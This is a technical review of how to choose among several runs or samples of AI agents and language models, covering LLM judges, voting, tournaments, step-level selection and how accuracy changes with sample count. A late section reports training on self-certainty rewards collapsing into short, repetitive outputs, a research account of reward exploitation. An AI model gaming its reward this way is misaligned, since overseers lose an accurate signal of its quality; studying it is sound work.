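Li and colleagues had five models choose among their own runs on General AgentBench. Each model compared two runs, kept the one it judged better and compared that with the next, so choosing among four runs took three comparisons. The table shows results averaged over the five models, and its last column gives the share of the available gain recovered.

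| Tasks | One run | Model's choice among 4 | Pass@4 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 24.2% | 29.7% | 49% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 25.2% | 30.0% | 64% |
| Reasoning over long documents | 38.0% | 42.7% | 58.7% | 23% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 52.2% | 66.4% | −1% |

The models recovered about half or more of the gain on search and coding, but none of it on tool use, which includes the customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench. Three of the five models did worse on tool use with four runs than with one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 52.7% to 44.0%.

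These shares are approximate because the "one run" column appears to come from the first run instead of the average of all four. For Gemini on tool use, that run scored 52.7%, clearly better than the second. When Gemini chose between the two runs, it scored 38.3%, against a pass@2 of 56.6%. Any choice scores at least as well as the worse run on each task, so the two runs' scores can add up to at most 38.3 + 56.6 = 94.9%. Subtracting the first run's 52.7% leaves at most 42.2% for the second. Part of Gemini's decline therefore comes from worse runs rather than bad choices. On other tasks, the error could make the judge look better than it was.

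Voting did at least as well as judging when a program or model could group matching answers. On the reasoning tasks, a vote over four runs averaged 50.1%, more than seven points higher than judging by comparison. On search, voting scored 25.1% and judging 24.2%.

Li and colleagues also report a "self-choice" score. The model marks each of its runs as correct or wrong, and the score measures how often it accepts runs that are in fact correct. This differs from a selector's accuracy because accepting wrong runs does not lower the score, so a judge that approved every run would get the best possible score.

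In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, acting as an outside judge, usually scored lower than the models did when judging their own runs, and on search tasks it accepted only about a third of the correct first runs. They suggest that a model is better at evaluating its own familiar way of working. But GPT-5 may just have been stricter, since the instructions told the judge not to trust the answers too much. Telling these explanations apart would also require knowing how many wrong runs each judge accepted.

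### A small judge for a large model's code

A judge can be useful even if it is much smaller than the model that wrote the candidates. *FunDM* (Panchal, 2026) uses Qwen3-8B to judge coding runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has about 60 times as many parameters. The runs come from CoderForge, a public collection of coding attempts with their test results.

Panchal used a model to judge 799 runs on 100 tasks, with eight runs for every task except one. The judge read the task and the recent part of each run, then predicted whether the final changes would pass the hidden tests. Panchal used the probability of "yes" as the run's score and returned the highest-scoring run for each task.

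A random choice would solve 54.9 tasks on average, and the judge solved 74. Every task had at least one passing run, so a perfect selector would solve all 100. The judge therefore recovered

$$\frac{74 - 54.9}{100 - 54.9} \approx 42\%$$

of the available gain. With only 100 tasks, the 95% margin on the 74 is nearly nine tasks either way, which puts the share somewhere between about 23% and 61%.

Every task also had at least one failing run. In ordinary use many tasks have only passing or only failing runs, so the same judge would add fewer than 19 points to overall accuracy.

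The judge's within-task AUROC was 0.76, which is high for a selector that never runs the code. Self-certainty averaged 0.615 on maths and science questions, but those tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

Panchal compared it with a method that scores how well each action matches the text before it, then averages the scores over the run. The method solved 44 tasks, fewer than choosing at random, and 58.2 after training on other tasks. Like token probabilities, it may score a failing run highly, because an action can follow naturally from the previous step even when the run is heading for failure.

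The judge can be made to use less compute without labels. Panchal trained a small add-on to reproduce the judge's probabilities using only the first 24 of the model's 36 layers. The add-on was trained five times, and the runs it picked solved 74.6 of the 100 tasks on average. It picked a different run from the full judge on 60 to 69 tasks, but its picks solved about as many, probably because several runs of a task often pass.

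### Ties, noise and the order of the candidates

A judge that gives whole-number scores often can't separate two candidates. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Kwok and colleagues found that an ordinary judge gave a successful and a failed run the same score in 26.7% of comparisons.

To fix this, they use the probabilities of all the possible scores instead of only the most likely score. Suppose a judge rates two patches from 1 to 5. It gives patch A a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4, and patch B 90% and 10%. The most likely score is 5 for both, but the expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9, so B wins.

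Kwok and colleagues use a scale of 20 levels and average over several criteria and repeated calls. For criterion $c$ and repeat $k$, let $q_{ck}(g)$ be the probability that the judge gives to score level $g$, whose numerical value is $\phi_g$. With $C$ criteria and $K$ repeats, the trajectory's score is

$$R = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k}\sum_{g} \phi_g\,q_{ck}(g).$$

Ties can hide the difference between a successful run and a failed one. In one pair of runs, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The successful run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs. The failed run stopped waiting, added indexes to a copy of the database and compared against that copy. The judge's written reasoning mentioned the flaw but described it as minor. Kwok and colleagues repeated the judge's comparison of the two runs 100 times.

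| Score | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary judge would have been right 56 times on average if its 88 ties had been broken at random. The finer scores raised this to 69 and 77, but they also turned some of the ties into confident-looking mistakes.

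Repeating the judgment reduces the effect of random variation. Over a larger set of Terminal-Bench runs, the expected score ranked the successful run first in 74.7% of comparisons with one judge call and 77.5% with sixteen. As with voting, repetition can't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

A broad question such as "Is this trajectory correct?" can also make the judge focus on whatever stands out most. Kwok and colleagues instead asked separately whether the run met all the requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether its logs were free of errors. Each criterion alone was 75.2% to 76.4% accurate, and averaging the three scores raised accuracy to 78.3%.

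Judges can also favour the candidate that comes first or second in the prompt. The simplest remedy is to ask each question in both orders, which doubles the cost. Kwok and colleagues instead begin their tournament by arranging the candidates in a random ring and comparing each with its neighbours, so that every candidate appears once in each position. The tournament then continues as follows:

1. Rank the candidates by their results in the ring.
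2. Take the best $k$ as reference candidates, called pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with each other.
4. Return the candidate with the highest average result.

A comparison isn't simply won or lost. If the scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are $R_i$ and $R_j$, candidate $i$ gets

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}$$

of a win and its opponent gets the rest. Even the largest possible difference is worth only 0.73 of a win, so one extreme judgment can't decide the tournament.

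With 20 candidates, comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons, while the tournament takes at most 39 with one pivot and 74 with three. On pools of 20 Terminal-Bench runs, a single run was right 52.6% of the time. Comparing every pair raised this to 67.4%. The tournament achieved most of that gain with one pivot, reaching 65.8%, and three pivots raised it only to 66.2%.

### What the finer judge recovers

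In their main tests, Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge runs by newer and stronger models. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of tasks in a single run. Using the judge to choose among five runs raised this to 86.5%. Always choosing the best run would have given 92.1%, so the judge achieved 38% of the possible gain.

On SWE-bench Verified, the pool held one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The judge reached 78.2%, which is 25% of the way from the pool's average of 76.1% to its ceiling of 84.4%. The best single model is a fairer baseline for a mixed pool than the average, because a developer could use that model every time. Claude Opus 4.5 alone reached 76.8%, so the judge beat it by 1.4 points, or seven of the 500 tasks.

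This accuracy requires many evaluations. With three criteria and eight repeats, each comparison takes 24, and comparing all ten pairs in a pool of five would take 240. The evaluations are cheap only compared with long agent runs by an expensive model.

The method also needs the judge's token probabilities, which many hosted models don't return. Kwok and colleagues got around this by having GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both runs and giving that analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced the scores. With one pass, these scores were right in 80.1% of Terminal-Bench comparisons, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

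### Criteria drawn from earlier failures

General criteria may miss the ways a particular agent tends to fail. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) use an agent's past trajectories to build a list of named failures, such as ending a run before the task is complete. Their selector, AdaMAST-Judge, turns these failures into questions for a language model and adds simple checks, such as the length of the run and the number of retries.

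They tested it on five runs per task from three Terminal-Bench agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Agent | Single run | LLM-as-a-Verifier | AdaMAST-Judge | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 61.8% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 61.2% | 72.4% | 80.5% |
| ForgeCode | 81.8% | 86.5% | 89.9% | 89.9% |

AdaMAST-Judge recovered 71%, 65% and all of the available gain. These are the highest shares among the judges discussed here, but the method uses more information, because it keeps only the criteria that best separate passing from failing runs on other tasks. The judge needs no label for the task at hand, but the developer must first have a set of tasks with known results.

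The 71.2% and 86.5% for LLM-as-a-Verifier are identical to figures that Kwok and colleagues report for runs by other models, so a developer should check that both selectors chose from the same runs before relying on the comparison. The gains over a single run don't depend on that comparison.

The failure list may matter less than how the method uses it. When Cemri and colleagues replaced the Terminal-Bench list with one from mathematical olympiad problems, accuracy was 74.2% for Terminus-2 and 72.4% for Claude Code, as good as with the Terminal-Bench list. Much of the improvement probably comes from the general checks and the labelled results used to choose among criteria.

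In a simpler test that doesn't need those labels, Cemri and colleagues counted how many of the listed failures appeared in each run and chose the run with the fewest. On the 17 ForgeCode tasks where some runs passed and others failed, the chosen run passed 67% of the time, compared with 58% for a random choice. The nine-point gain closes about 21% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing a passing run, but it amounts to only one or two tasks.

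### Judging every step

A judge can also choose between actions while the agent is working. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, use two models:

1. The generator proposes N next actions from the same history.
2. The selector reads the task, the history and all N actions, but not the generator's private reasoning.
3. It picks the action most likely to make real progress.
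4. The agent carries out that action alone and adds the result to the history.
5. The process repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit.

This uses the list form, with one selector call per step. Bhandari and colleagues found that pairwise tournaments took too much compute to repeat at every step.

The evaluation used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench and two generators, K2-Horizon-375B and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. The selectors were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The pass rates are averages over both selectors, and the token counts are ranges across them.

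| Generator | Actions per step | Pass rate | Output tokens, relative to one action | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 1.0 | 70 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 3.6–3.9 | 41 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 5.6–6.3 | 34–37 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 1.0 | 65 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 5.2–5.7 | 40–41 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 8.2–8.7 | 34 |

Generating eight proposals per step adds fewer tokens than one might expect, because the runs become much shorter. But these counts include only output tokens. The selector also has to read the growing history at every step, so the increase in cost depends on the price of input tokens and on how well the software reuses earlier computation.

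Both selectors were stronger than the generators. Bhandari and colleagues estimate that each would solve 82% to 90% of the tasks alone, more than any combination in the table. When paired with Qwen3.6, the selector also wrote 89,000 to 125,000 tokens per attempt, while Qwen3.6 wrote only 50,000 without a selector. A developer with access to such a selector should first test it as the agent. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could select equally well among its own actions.

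Kwok and colleagues also applied their judge at each step. With nine proposed actions per step, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a customer-service benchmark, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench.

In theory, step selection doesn't require the judge to find the best action every time. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance of eventual success if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then continues without a selector, and let $V(s)$ be the average of this chance over the actions it would normally take. Bhandari and colleagues prove that selection does no harm if

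$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] \ge 0,$$

averaged over the actions the selector picks and the situations the agent reaches while using it. Some bad choices are acceptable if better ones outweigh them. A developer can't check the condition directly, because $Q$ is unknown.

The selectors shifted the agents towards actions that edited files or ran tests, and away from ones that only read files. For Qwen3.6 with eight proposals, the share of attempts that ended in a wrong submission fell from 44.9% to 34.6%. For K2-Horizon, fewer attempts ran out of room for more text. The selectors also tended to choose longer commands, which may reflect useful work or a bias towards length. Runs were shorter, which suggests that at least some of the longer commands were useful.

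Bhandari and colleagues did not compare their method with choosing among complete runs using the same selectors and number of tokens, so it is unclear which uses computation better when both are possible.

### N runs need N environments

An agent can often make only one complete run at a task. Choosing among N complete runs requires N separate environments that all start from the same state. Benchmarks make this easy by giving each run its own isolated copy of the software. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on a user's computer has no such copies, because the user's machine is the environment. Running the attempts one after another doesn't solve the problem, since the first run may already have changed files, installed software or sent a message.

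Copies are practical when the task affects only a code repository, but much harder to make when it involves accounts, payments or other people. Selecting one action at each step avoids the need for copies because the rejected actions never run.

TurboAgent, an extension that Kwok and colleagues built for the coding agent Claude Code, works within the same constraint. It sits between the agent program and the service that runs the model. It sends each request to the model several times in parallel and uses their tournament to choose one response, and only that response reaches the user's machine. Because the agent program normally sends a new request at each step, TurboAgent in effect chooses one step at a time.

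## How each method behaves as the number of samples grows

Drawing more samples never lowers pass@N, but a selector's accuracy can rise, stay the same or fall. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used a public set of 10,000 samples for each of 128 MATH problems. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pass@N reached 98% while majority voting stayed near 43%.

### Three limits

The expected accuracy of random choice stays at pass@1 however many samples are drawn. Majority voting converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Top-score selection relies on increasingly extreme scores. On average, the top-scoring sample among 8 lies in the top 11% of the scores the model would produce for that question, compared with the top 1.5% for 64 samples and the top 0.4% for 256.

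One theoretical result seems to favour top-score selection. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that voting needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the correct answer's lead over its closest rival, while best-of-N needs a number proportional to $1/\Delta$. The best-of-N result assumes a score that ranks the correct answer above every other, so one correct sample is enough. In the earlier example, where the correct answer had 40% and its rival 35%, voting needed about 800 samples to be right 95% of the time. With such a score, best-of-N would need only six, because $1-0.6^6 \approx 95\%$.

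Huang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the model's own probability for each answer is such a score whenever the correct answer is the most common. But a developer doesn't know these probabilities and would have to estimate them by counting how often each answer appears among the samples, which is majority voting. The result therefore compares majority voting with pass@N, and is little evidence about how an imperfect score would behave.

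### Where top-score selection ends up

Take one question, and let $p$ be the chance that a sample is correct. For a high threshold $t$, let $S_c(t)$ be the chance that a correct sample scores above $t$ and $S_w(t)$ the same chance for an incorrect one. By Bayes' rule, a sample that scores above $t$ is correct with probability

$$\frac{p\,S_c(t)}{p\,S_c(t) + (1-p)\,S_w(t)} = \frac{pL}{pL + 1 - p}, \qquad L = \frac{S_c(t)}{S_w(t)}.$$

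For any threshold $t$ that samples can exceed, a large enough pool almost certainly contains a sample that scores above $t$, so the top-scoring sample does too. If the ratio approaches a limit $L$ as $t$ rises, and the score distributions are smooth near the top, the accuracy of top-score selection tends to $pL/(pL+1-p)$ as the pool grows.

| L | Limit when p = 30% | Limit when p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
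| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 56% | 82% |
| 10 | 81% | 94% |

At $L=1$ the highest score is no better than a random pick. Below 1 it is worse, and a larger pool eventually does harm.

The ratio has a simple geometric meaning. Lower the threshold from above the highest score to below the lowest, and plot $S_c$ against $S_w$ along the way. This gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). AUROC is the area under the whole curve, while $L$ is its slope at the origin. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove the limit in this form. They also give the accuracy for any $N \ge 2$. Writing $F$ for $S_w$ and $T(F)$ for the height of the curve, it is

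$$1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1 \big[(1-p)(1-F)+p\,(1-T(F))\big]^{N-1}\,dF.$$

The expression in square brackets is the chance that one other sample scores below an incorrect sample at position $F$. Raising it to the power $N-1$ gives the chance that all the other samples score below it. The integral averages over the positions of an incorrect sample, so the formula subtracts the total chance that an incorrect sample scores highest.

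With two samples, the formula depends on the ROC curve only through AUROC, so AUROC was enough to calculate the gain from a pair. When N is large, the exponent in the formula makes the contribution of the curve negligible except near the origin.

Accuracy with few samples is a poor predictor of accuracy with many. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a score's accuracy has a limit below 100%, other scores exist that perform almost identically up to any chosen sample count, after which their accuracy goes to 0% or 100%. They also found a mild version of this in practice when they had several language models score 1,000 answers from Qwen3-1.7B to one GSM8K question. The scoring models were almost equally good at choosing among up to three answers, but their accuracy diverged in larger pools.

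Short extrapolations may still work. Iyengar fitted a simple power law to the accuracy of top-score selection with two to six runs per task on SWE-bench Verified, then used it to predict accuracy for pools of up to 16 runs. The average error was 1.6 points. Iyengar's own, more detailed model had an error of 3.3 points, so knowing the form of the limit doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

Accuracy on one question can fall as N grows only if the ROC curve is non-concave, meaning that over some range, samples with higher scores are less likely to be correct. This can happen even when the score has no obvious fault. For example, correct and incorrect samples might both have normally distributed scores, with a higher average for correct samples. If the incorrect samples' scores vary even slightly more, incorrect samples eventually outnumber correct ones at the highest scores, and $L$ is zero.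 If both groups' scores vary equally, $L$ is infinite and accuracy approaches 100%, though N may have to be enormous. Kang and colleagues found roughly normal distributions of self-certainty on MATH, with a higher average for correct samples, but a histogram of 64 samples per question can't show what happens at the extremes.

The same mathematics applies to judges, because it doesn't depend on where the score comes from. *SWE-World* (2026) compared three trained judges on runs of one coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. A single run solved 55.0% of the tasks. With eight runs to choose from, the paper's new judge reached 68.2% and was still improving, while the other two reached 59.4% and 59.6%. One of these had levelled off at about five runs, and the other fluctuated from three runs onwards. *SWE-World* attributes its judge's advantage to the predicted test report that the judge writes before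 giving a verdict.

Universal self-consistency can also get worse with more candidates. Kang and colleagues cite earlier results in which its accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of candidates rose from 8 to 16.

### One faulty sample in a hundred

Suppose that 1% of a model's samples are faulty, perhaps because they repeat one sentence until they reach the token limit, and that these samples get the highest scores. Top-score selection then returns a faulty sample whenever the pool contains one. With $N$ samples, the chance of this is $1-0.99^N$, which is 8% for 8 samples, 47% for 64 and 92% for 256.

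An invented question shows what this does to accuracy. The model is correct 60% of the time, and the score has four levels.

| Score level | Share of samples | Correct at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Top (faulty) | 1% | 0% |
| High | 30% | 80% |
| Middle | 40% | 60% |
| Low | 29% | 41% |

Apart from the faulty samples, a higher score always means a better chance of being correct. The AUROC is 0.65, above the average of 0.615 that Zhou and colleagues measured for self-certainty. The next table shows the accuracy of top-score selection, with ties broken at random, and of two possible fixes.

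| N | Highest score | Highest score after a filter that catches 90% of faulty samples | Random pick from the top and high levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 8 | 73% | 78% | 77% |
| 16 | 68% | 79% | 77% |
| 64 | 42% | 75% | 77% |
| 256 | 6% | 62% | 77% |

This selector gains 13 points with eight samples, but by 64 samples it is worse than a random pick. This can happen even when the AUROC is above 0.5, because AUROC is an average over pairs, and faulty samples make up only 2.5% of the incorrect ones, too few to affect it much.

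Measures of how far selection moves the output can also understate its effect on rare outputs. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper bound of $\log N - 1 + 1/N$ on the KL divergence between the outputs of top-score selection and the model's ordinary outputs. This bound grows only from 1.2 at N = 8 to 3.2 at N = 64. But selection can make a rare kind of output up to N times as common, and in this example it comes close to doing so at N = 8.

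A program can filter out faulty samples without labels by rejecting those that have no final answer, stop at the token limit, repeat themselves or contain code that doesn't parse. But an imperfect filter misses some, so the problem returns at larger N. If the filter catches 90% of faulty samples, a pool of 640 is as likely to contain one after filtering as a pool of 64 was without the filter. This is why the third column of the table falls again at large N.

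The last column uses a different rule, which treats every sample above a fixed threshold as equally good. Its accuracy rises to the share of those samples that are correct, here 24 out of 31, and stays there. Iyengar gives the general formula for one question. If a sample passes the threshold with probability $s$ and is both correct and above it with probability $a$, then a random choice among the samples that pass succeeds with probability

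$$\frac as\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big).$$

This counts a pool where no sample passes as a failure, whereas in the table the choice falls back to the next level down. In either case, faulty samples keep a fixed share of the eligible pool instead of being chosen whenever they appear. With a trustworthy score, though, the rule gives up some quality, because the top-scoring samples would be better than the average one above the threshold.

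Aminian and colleagues study soft best-of-N, which draws the winner at random, giving sample $i$ with score $r_i$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta r_i}$. At $\beta=0$ this is random choice, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches top-score selection. Suppose $\beta=1$, all the ordinary samples have the same score, and the faulty 1% score three points higher. The method then returns a faulty sample about 17% of the time in a large pool, compared with 92% for top-score selection from 256 samples. A small $\beta$ reduces these errors but also discards much of the useful information in the score, so choosing $\beta$ well takes some labelled tasks.

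When answers can match, a rank-weighted vote limits the damage in a similar way. Kang and colleagues proposed it partly because "spuriously high confidence scores" can distort selection by self-certainty. If a fraction $f$ of a large pool holds the top ranks and the vote uses exponent $k$, those samples get $1-(1-f)^{k+1}$ of the total weight. For $f=1\%$, this is 2% when $k=1$ and 2.2% when $k=1.2$, whatever the size of the pool. In the invented question, the correct answer holds 67% of the weight with $k=1$, so it would win almost every large vote even if all the incorrect samples agreed. The faulty samples have more influence under DeepConf's strict filter, because they make up a tenth of the voters when it keeps only the top 10% of samples.

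### Two curves that disagree

Kang and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of samples for several confidence scores on LiveBench-Math. Self-certainty was the only score that kept improving at both 32 and 64 samples. The others, including perplexity and entropy, levelled off or fell after 16. In similar plots for larger models and a wider range of tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy with self-certainty occasionally dropped and had no consistent upward trend. Accuracy with random choice stayed flat, as expected.

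The disagreement is smaller than it appears because the improvement in the first study was already slow. The next table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column uses 32 samples for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | First extractable answer | Self-certainty, N = 8 | Self-certainty, largest N |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 17.7% | 20.9% | 22.0% |
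| GSM8K | 82.1% | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| MATH | 49.1% | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| CRUXEval-O | 42.9% | 45.4% | 45.8% |

Self-certainty got 73% to 84% of its total gain from the first eight samples. Using four or eight times as many samples added only 0.5 to 2.1 points. Majority voting gained more from the same increase, 1.6 to 4.8 points. The contrast was sharper for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where going from 4 samples to 64 raised accuracy from 83.3% to 84.1% with self-certainty and from 83.6% to 87.6% with majority voting.

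A slow rise like this can easily disappear in a noisier experiment. The two studies differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Kang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Models from 14 to 120 billion parameters, mostly trained for long reasoning |
| Tasks | Maths, in the plot that compares scores | Several kinds of task |
| Pools | First N of 64 samples, five repetitions | 50 random draws for each N |
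| Samples without an answer | Removed for every score | Outlier filter described only for Lowest Centroid |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 0.7, or 1.0 for logic puzzles |

The kind of task explains only part of the difference. Self-certainty did worst on customer service, but Zhao and colleagues found little benefit on short answers either. With 64 samples, its average change from pass@1 across their five main models was +2.7 points on AIME 2025, −0.7 on Minerva Math and +0.8 on SynLogic. The AIME gain comes from Ministral-3-14B, which improved by 15.8 points, or about five of the 30 problems, while the other four models averaged −0.5.

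The choice of model probably matters more. Ministral is the only instruction-tuned model among the five, which makes it the closest to the Llama model that Kang and colleagues used. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, lost accuracy with self-certainty on five of the six benchmarks. For its smaller relative, GPT-OSS-20B, Zhou and colleagues found that self-certainty was close to chance at separating correct from incorrect samples of the same question. A score that weak can't make accuracy rise as samples are added. But long reasoning alone doesn't make self-certainty useless, since it still beat the first answer by 2.7 points for the distilled DeepSeek model.

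Filtering could also have kept the curve in the first study smoother. But self-certainty already gave low scores to samples without an answer, while perplexity favoured them, so the filter should have helped the other scores more. Those scores still levelled off. For self-certainty, the missing filter is therefore a plausible cause of the drops only if the newer models produce some other kind of faulty sample.

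Some of the unsteadiness may be measurement error, because AIME and τ²-Bench have so few tasks that a few changed choices make a visible dip. Repeating the draw 50 times doesn't remove this error, because every draw uses the same questions and stored samples. If the draws are without replacement, a draw of 64 from a pool of 64 always contains the same samples, so the variation between draws shrinks to zero even though the result is no more certain. In the first study, each pool contains all the smaller ones, so neighbouring points move together and the curve looks smoother.

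A direct test would compute both curves for the same models from the same stored samples, with and without a common filter. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that self-certainty's gain, where there is one, is mostly complete by about eight samples, and that larger pools need a separate check.

### Choosing N

A developer can find a suitable N with a few hundred labelled tasks that resemble the real ones.

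1. Draw $n$ samples for each task, with $n$ at least four times the largest N under consideration.
2. Apply the filters that the finished system will use, and rank the rejected samples below all the others.
3. For each N, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, calculate pass@N and the selector's accuracy.
4. Plot both against N, with pass@1 as a horizontal line.
5. Choose the smallest N after which the selector's further gain is too small to justify the cost.
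6. Measure the accuracy at that N again on tasks that played no part in the choice.

For top-score selection, step 3 needs no random draws. Sort the $n$ samples of a task by score, and let $c_{(r)}$ be 1 if the sample at rank $r$ is correct and 0 otherwise. That sample wins in a random pool of N if the pool contains it and $N-1$ samples ranked below it. Without ties, the average accuracy over all possible pools is therefore

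$$\sum_{r=1}^{n-N+1} c_{(r)}\,\binom{n-r}{N-1}\Big/\binom{n}{N}.$$

The top-ranked sample has weight $N/n$ in this sum. At $N=n$ the result for a task depends entirely on that one sample, which is why the pool in step 1 is larger than $N$. Keeping $n$ at four times $N$ limits the sample's weight to a quarter. For votes and tournaments, it is simpler to draw many random pools and average the results.

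The two curves should appear together because either can mislead alone. If pass@N keeps rising while the selector's curve stays flat, the extra samples include correct answers that the selector doesn't choose, and the money is better spent on improving the selector. If both are flat, the model has probably solved nearly every problem it can, and only a different model or prompt will help. If the selector's curve falls, the developer should use the number of samples at the peak or look at the samples chosen from large pools. Reading twenty of them will often reveal a fault that a simple filter can catch.

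Taking many more samples can improve accuracy only slightly. In Kang and colleagues' LiveCodeBench test, generating 64 programs per problem instead of 8 raised self-certainty's accuracy by 0.7 points for both models, or seven more correct answers per thousand problems.

Extrapolating from pass@1 alone usually overestimates pass@N. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average MATH problem in Iyengar's data 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

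The best configuration of a selector can also change with N. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar used a language model to estimate whether each patch was correct. With a single run, rejecting patches rated below 0.5 lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected patches were correct and there were no others to use instead. Iyengar's planning method chose no filter for one run, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Across several benchmarks, the best version of this method came within 0.02 to 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. However, the best version varied by setting, and one version lost 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified.

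The best N for one model may be wrong for its successor, so it needs to be measured again for each new model. Iyengar measured how often incorrect programs for the HumanEval problems passed the original, less thorough tests. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they can be harder to detect.

### When self-certainty is a training reward

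Several papers use self-certainty to train a model instead of choosing among its outputs. They also report a number of samples per prompt, but this number has a different role. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of samples for each prompt. Sample $i$ with reward $r_i$ then gets the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes samples with positive values more probable and the rest less probable. Every sample in the group affects the update, so the group size mainly determines how precisely the method estimates the average reward. A faulty sample with a high score also does more lasting harm. A selector returns it once, while training makes similar samples more common in the next round.

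Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a small reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, usually with 16 samples per prompt. They used self-certainty and three other confidence scores as rewards, and compared them with rewards from real tests. With all four scores, the model improved at first and then deteriorated. With self-certainty, accuracy on LiveCodeBench had fallen to 9.3% by step 200, while training with real tests had reached 15.4% by step 100. The number of samples per prompt and the temperature affected how soon the decline came but didn't prevent it. Jin and colleagues recommend a moderate number of samples, a high temperature and stopping training early.

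After 100 training steps with the four confidence rewards, the average response had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and repetition had increased at least seventeenfold. This suggests that text with extreme confidence scores tends to be short and repetitive. Training changes the model, so the highest-scoring samples of an unchanged model may not have these traits, but the results are a good reason to check for such samples before choosing from a large pool by self-certainty.

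He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with a range of rewards that a model computes from its own outputs. They argue that such training strengthens the model's existing preferences, so it helps when the answers the model is initially confident in tend to be correct and fails otherwise. In their experiments, the timing of the decline depended more on this initial match between confidence and correctness than on the training settings. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse.

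The starting model also helps explain why results differ so much between papers. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, self-certainty improved Qwen2.5-3B on maths and made its responses longer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that rewards without labels worked for Qwen models on maths and science, where the models had strong relevant pretraining, but not for Llama models or for Qwen on graph problems.

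Selection and training reach the same accuracy in one limiting case. Dorner and colleagues consider a reward of 1 for every sample whose score exceeds a fixed threshold and 0 for the rest. As the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks to zero, the best trained model produces exactly the samples that the threshold would have accepted. Its accuracy is then $pL/(pL+1-p)$, with $L$ measured at that threshold. This holds only while the score stays fixed. When the reward is the model's current self-certainty, each update also changes the score, so a developer can't use a curve of accuracy against samples per prompt in training to decide how many candidates to draw for selection.

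## Checking that a selector beats random choice

Many of the reported gains from selectors are one to five percentage points, on benchmarks of only 30 to 200 tasks. Chance alone can produce differences that large, so a developer needs a test that distinguishes a real gain from lucky picks.

### The test

1. Collect M labelled tasks that played no part in designing or tuning the selector, and keep the labels out of its reach.
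2. Draw one pool of samples for each task and save the texts, the scores and the token counts.
3. Run every selector on the saved pools and record which candidate it returns.
4. Grade every sample once.
5. For each task $t$, let $s_t$ be 1 if the returned candidate is correct and 0 otherwise, let $r_t$ be the share of correct candidates in the pool, and compute $d_t = s_t - r_t$.
6. Report the averages of $s_t$ and $r_t$, which are the accuracies of the selector and of random choice, with pass@N beside them.
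7. Draw M tasks at random with replacement, average their $d_t$, and repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval for the gain.

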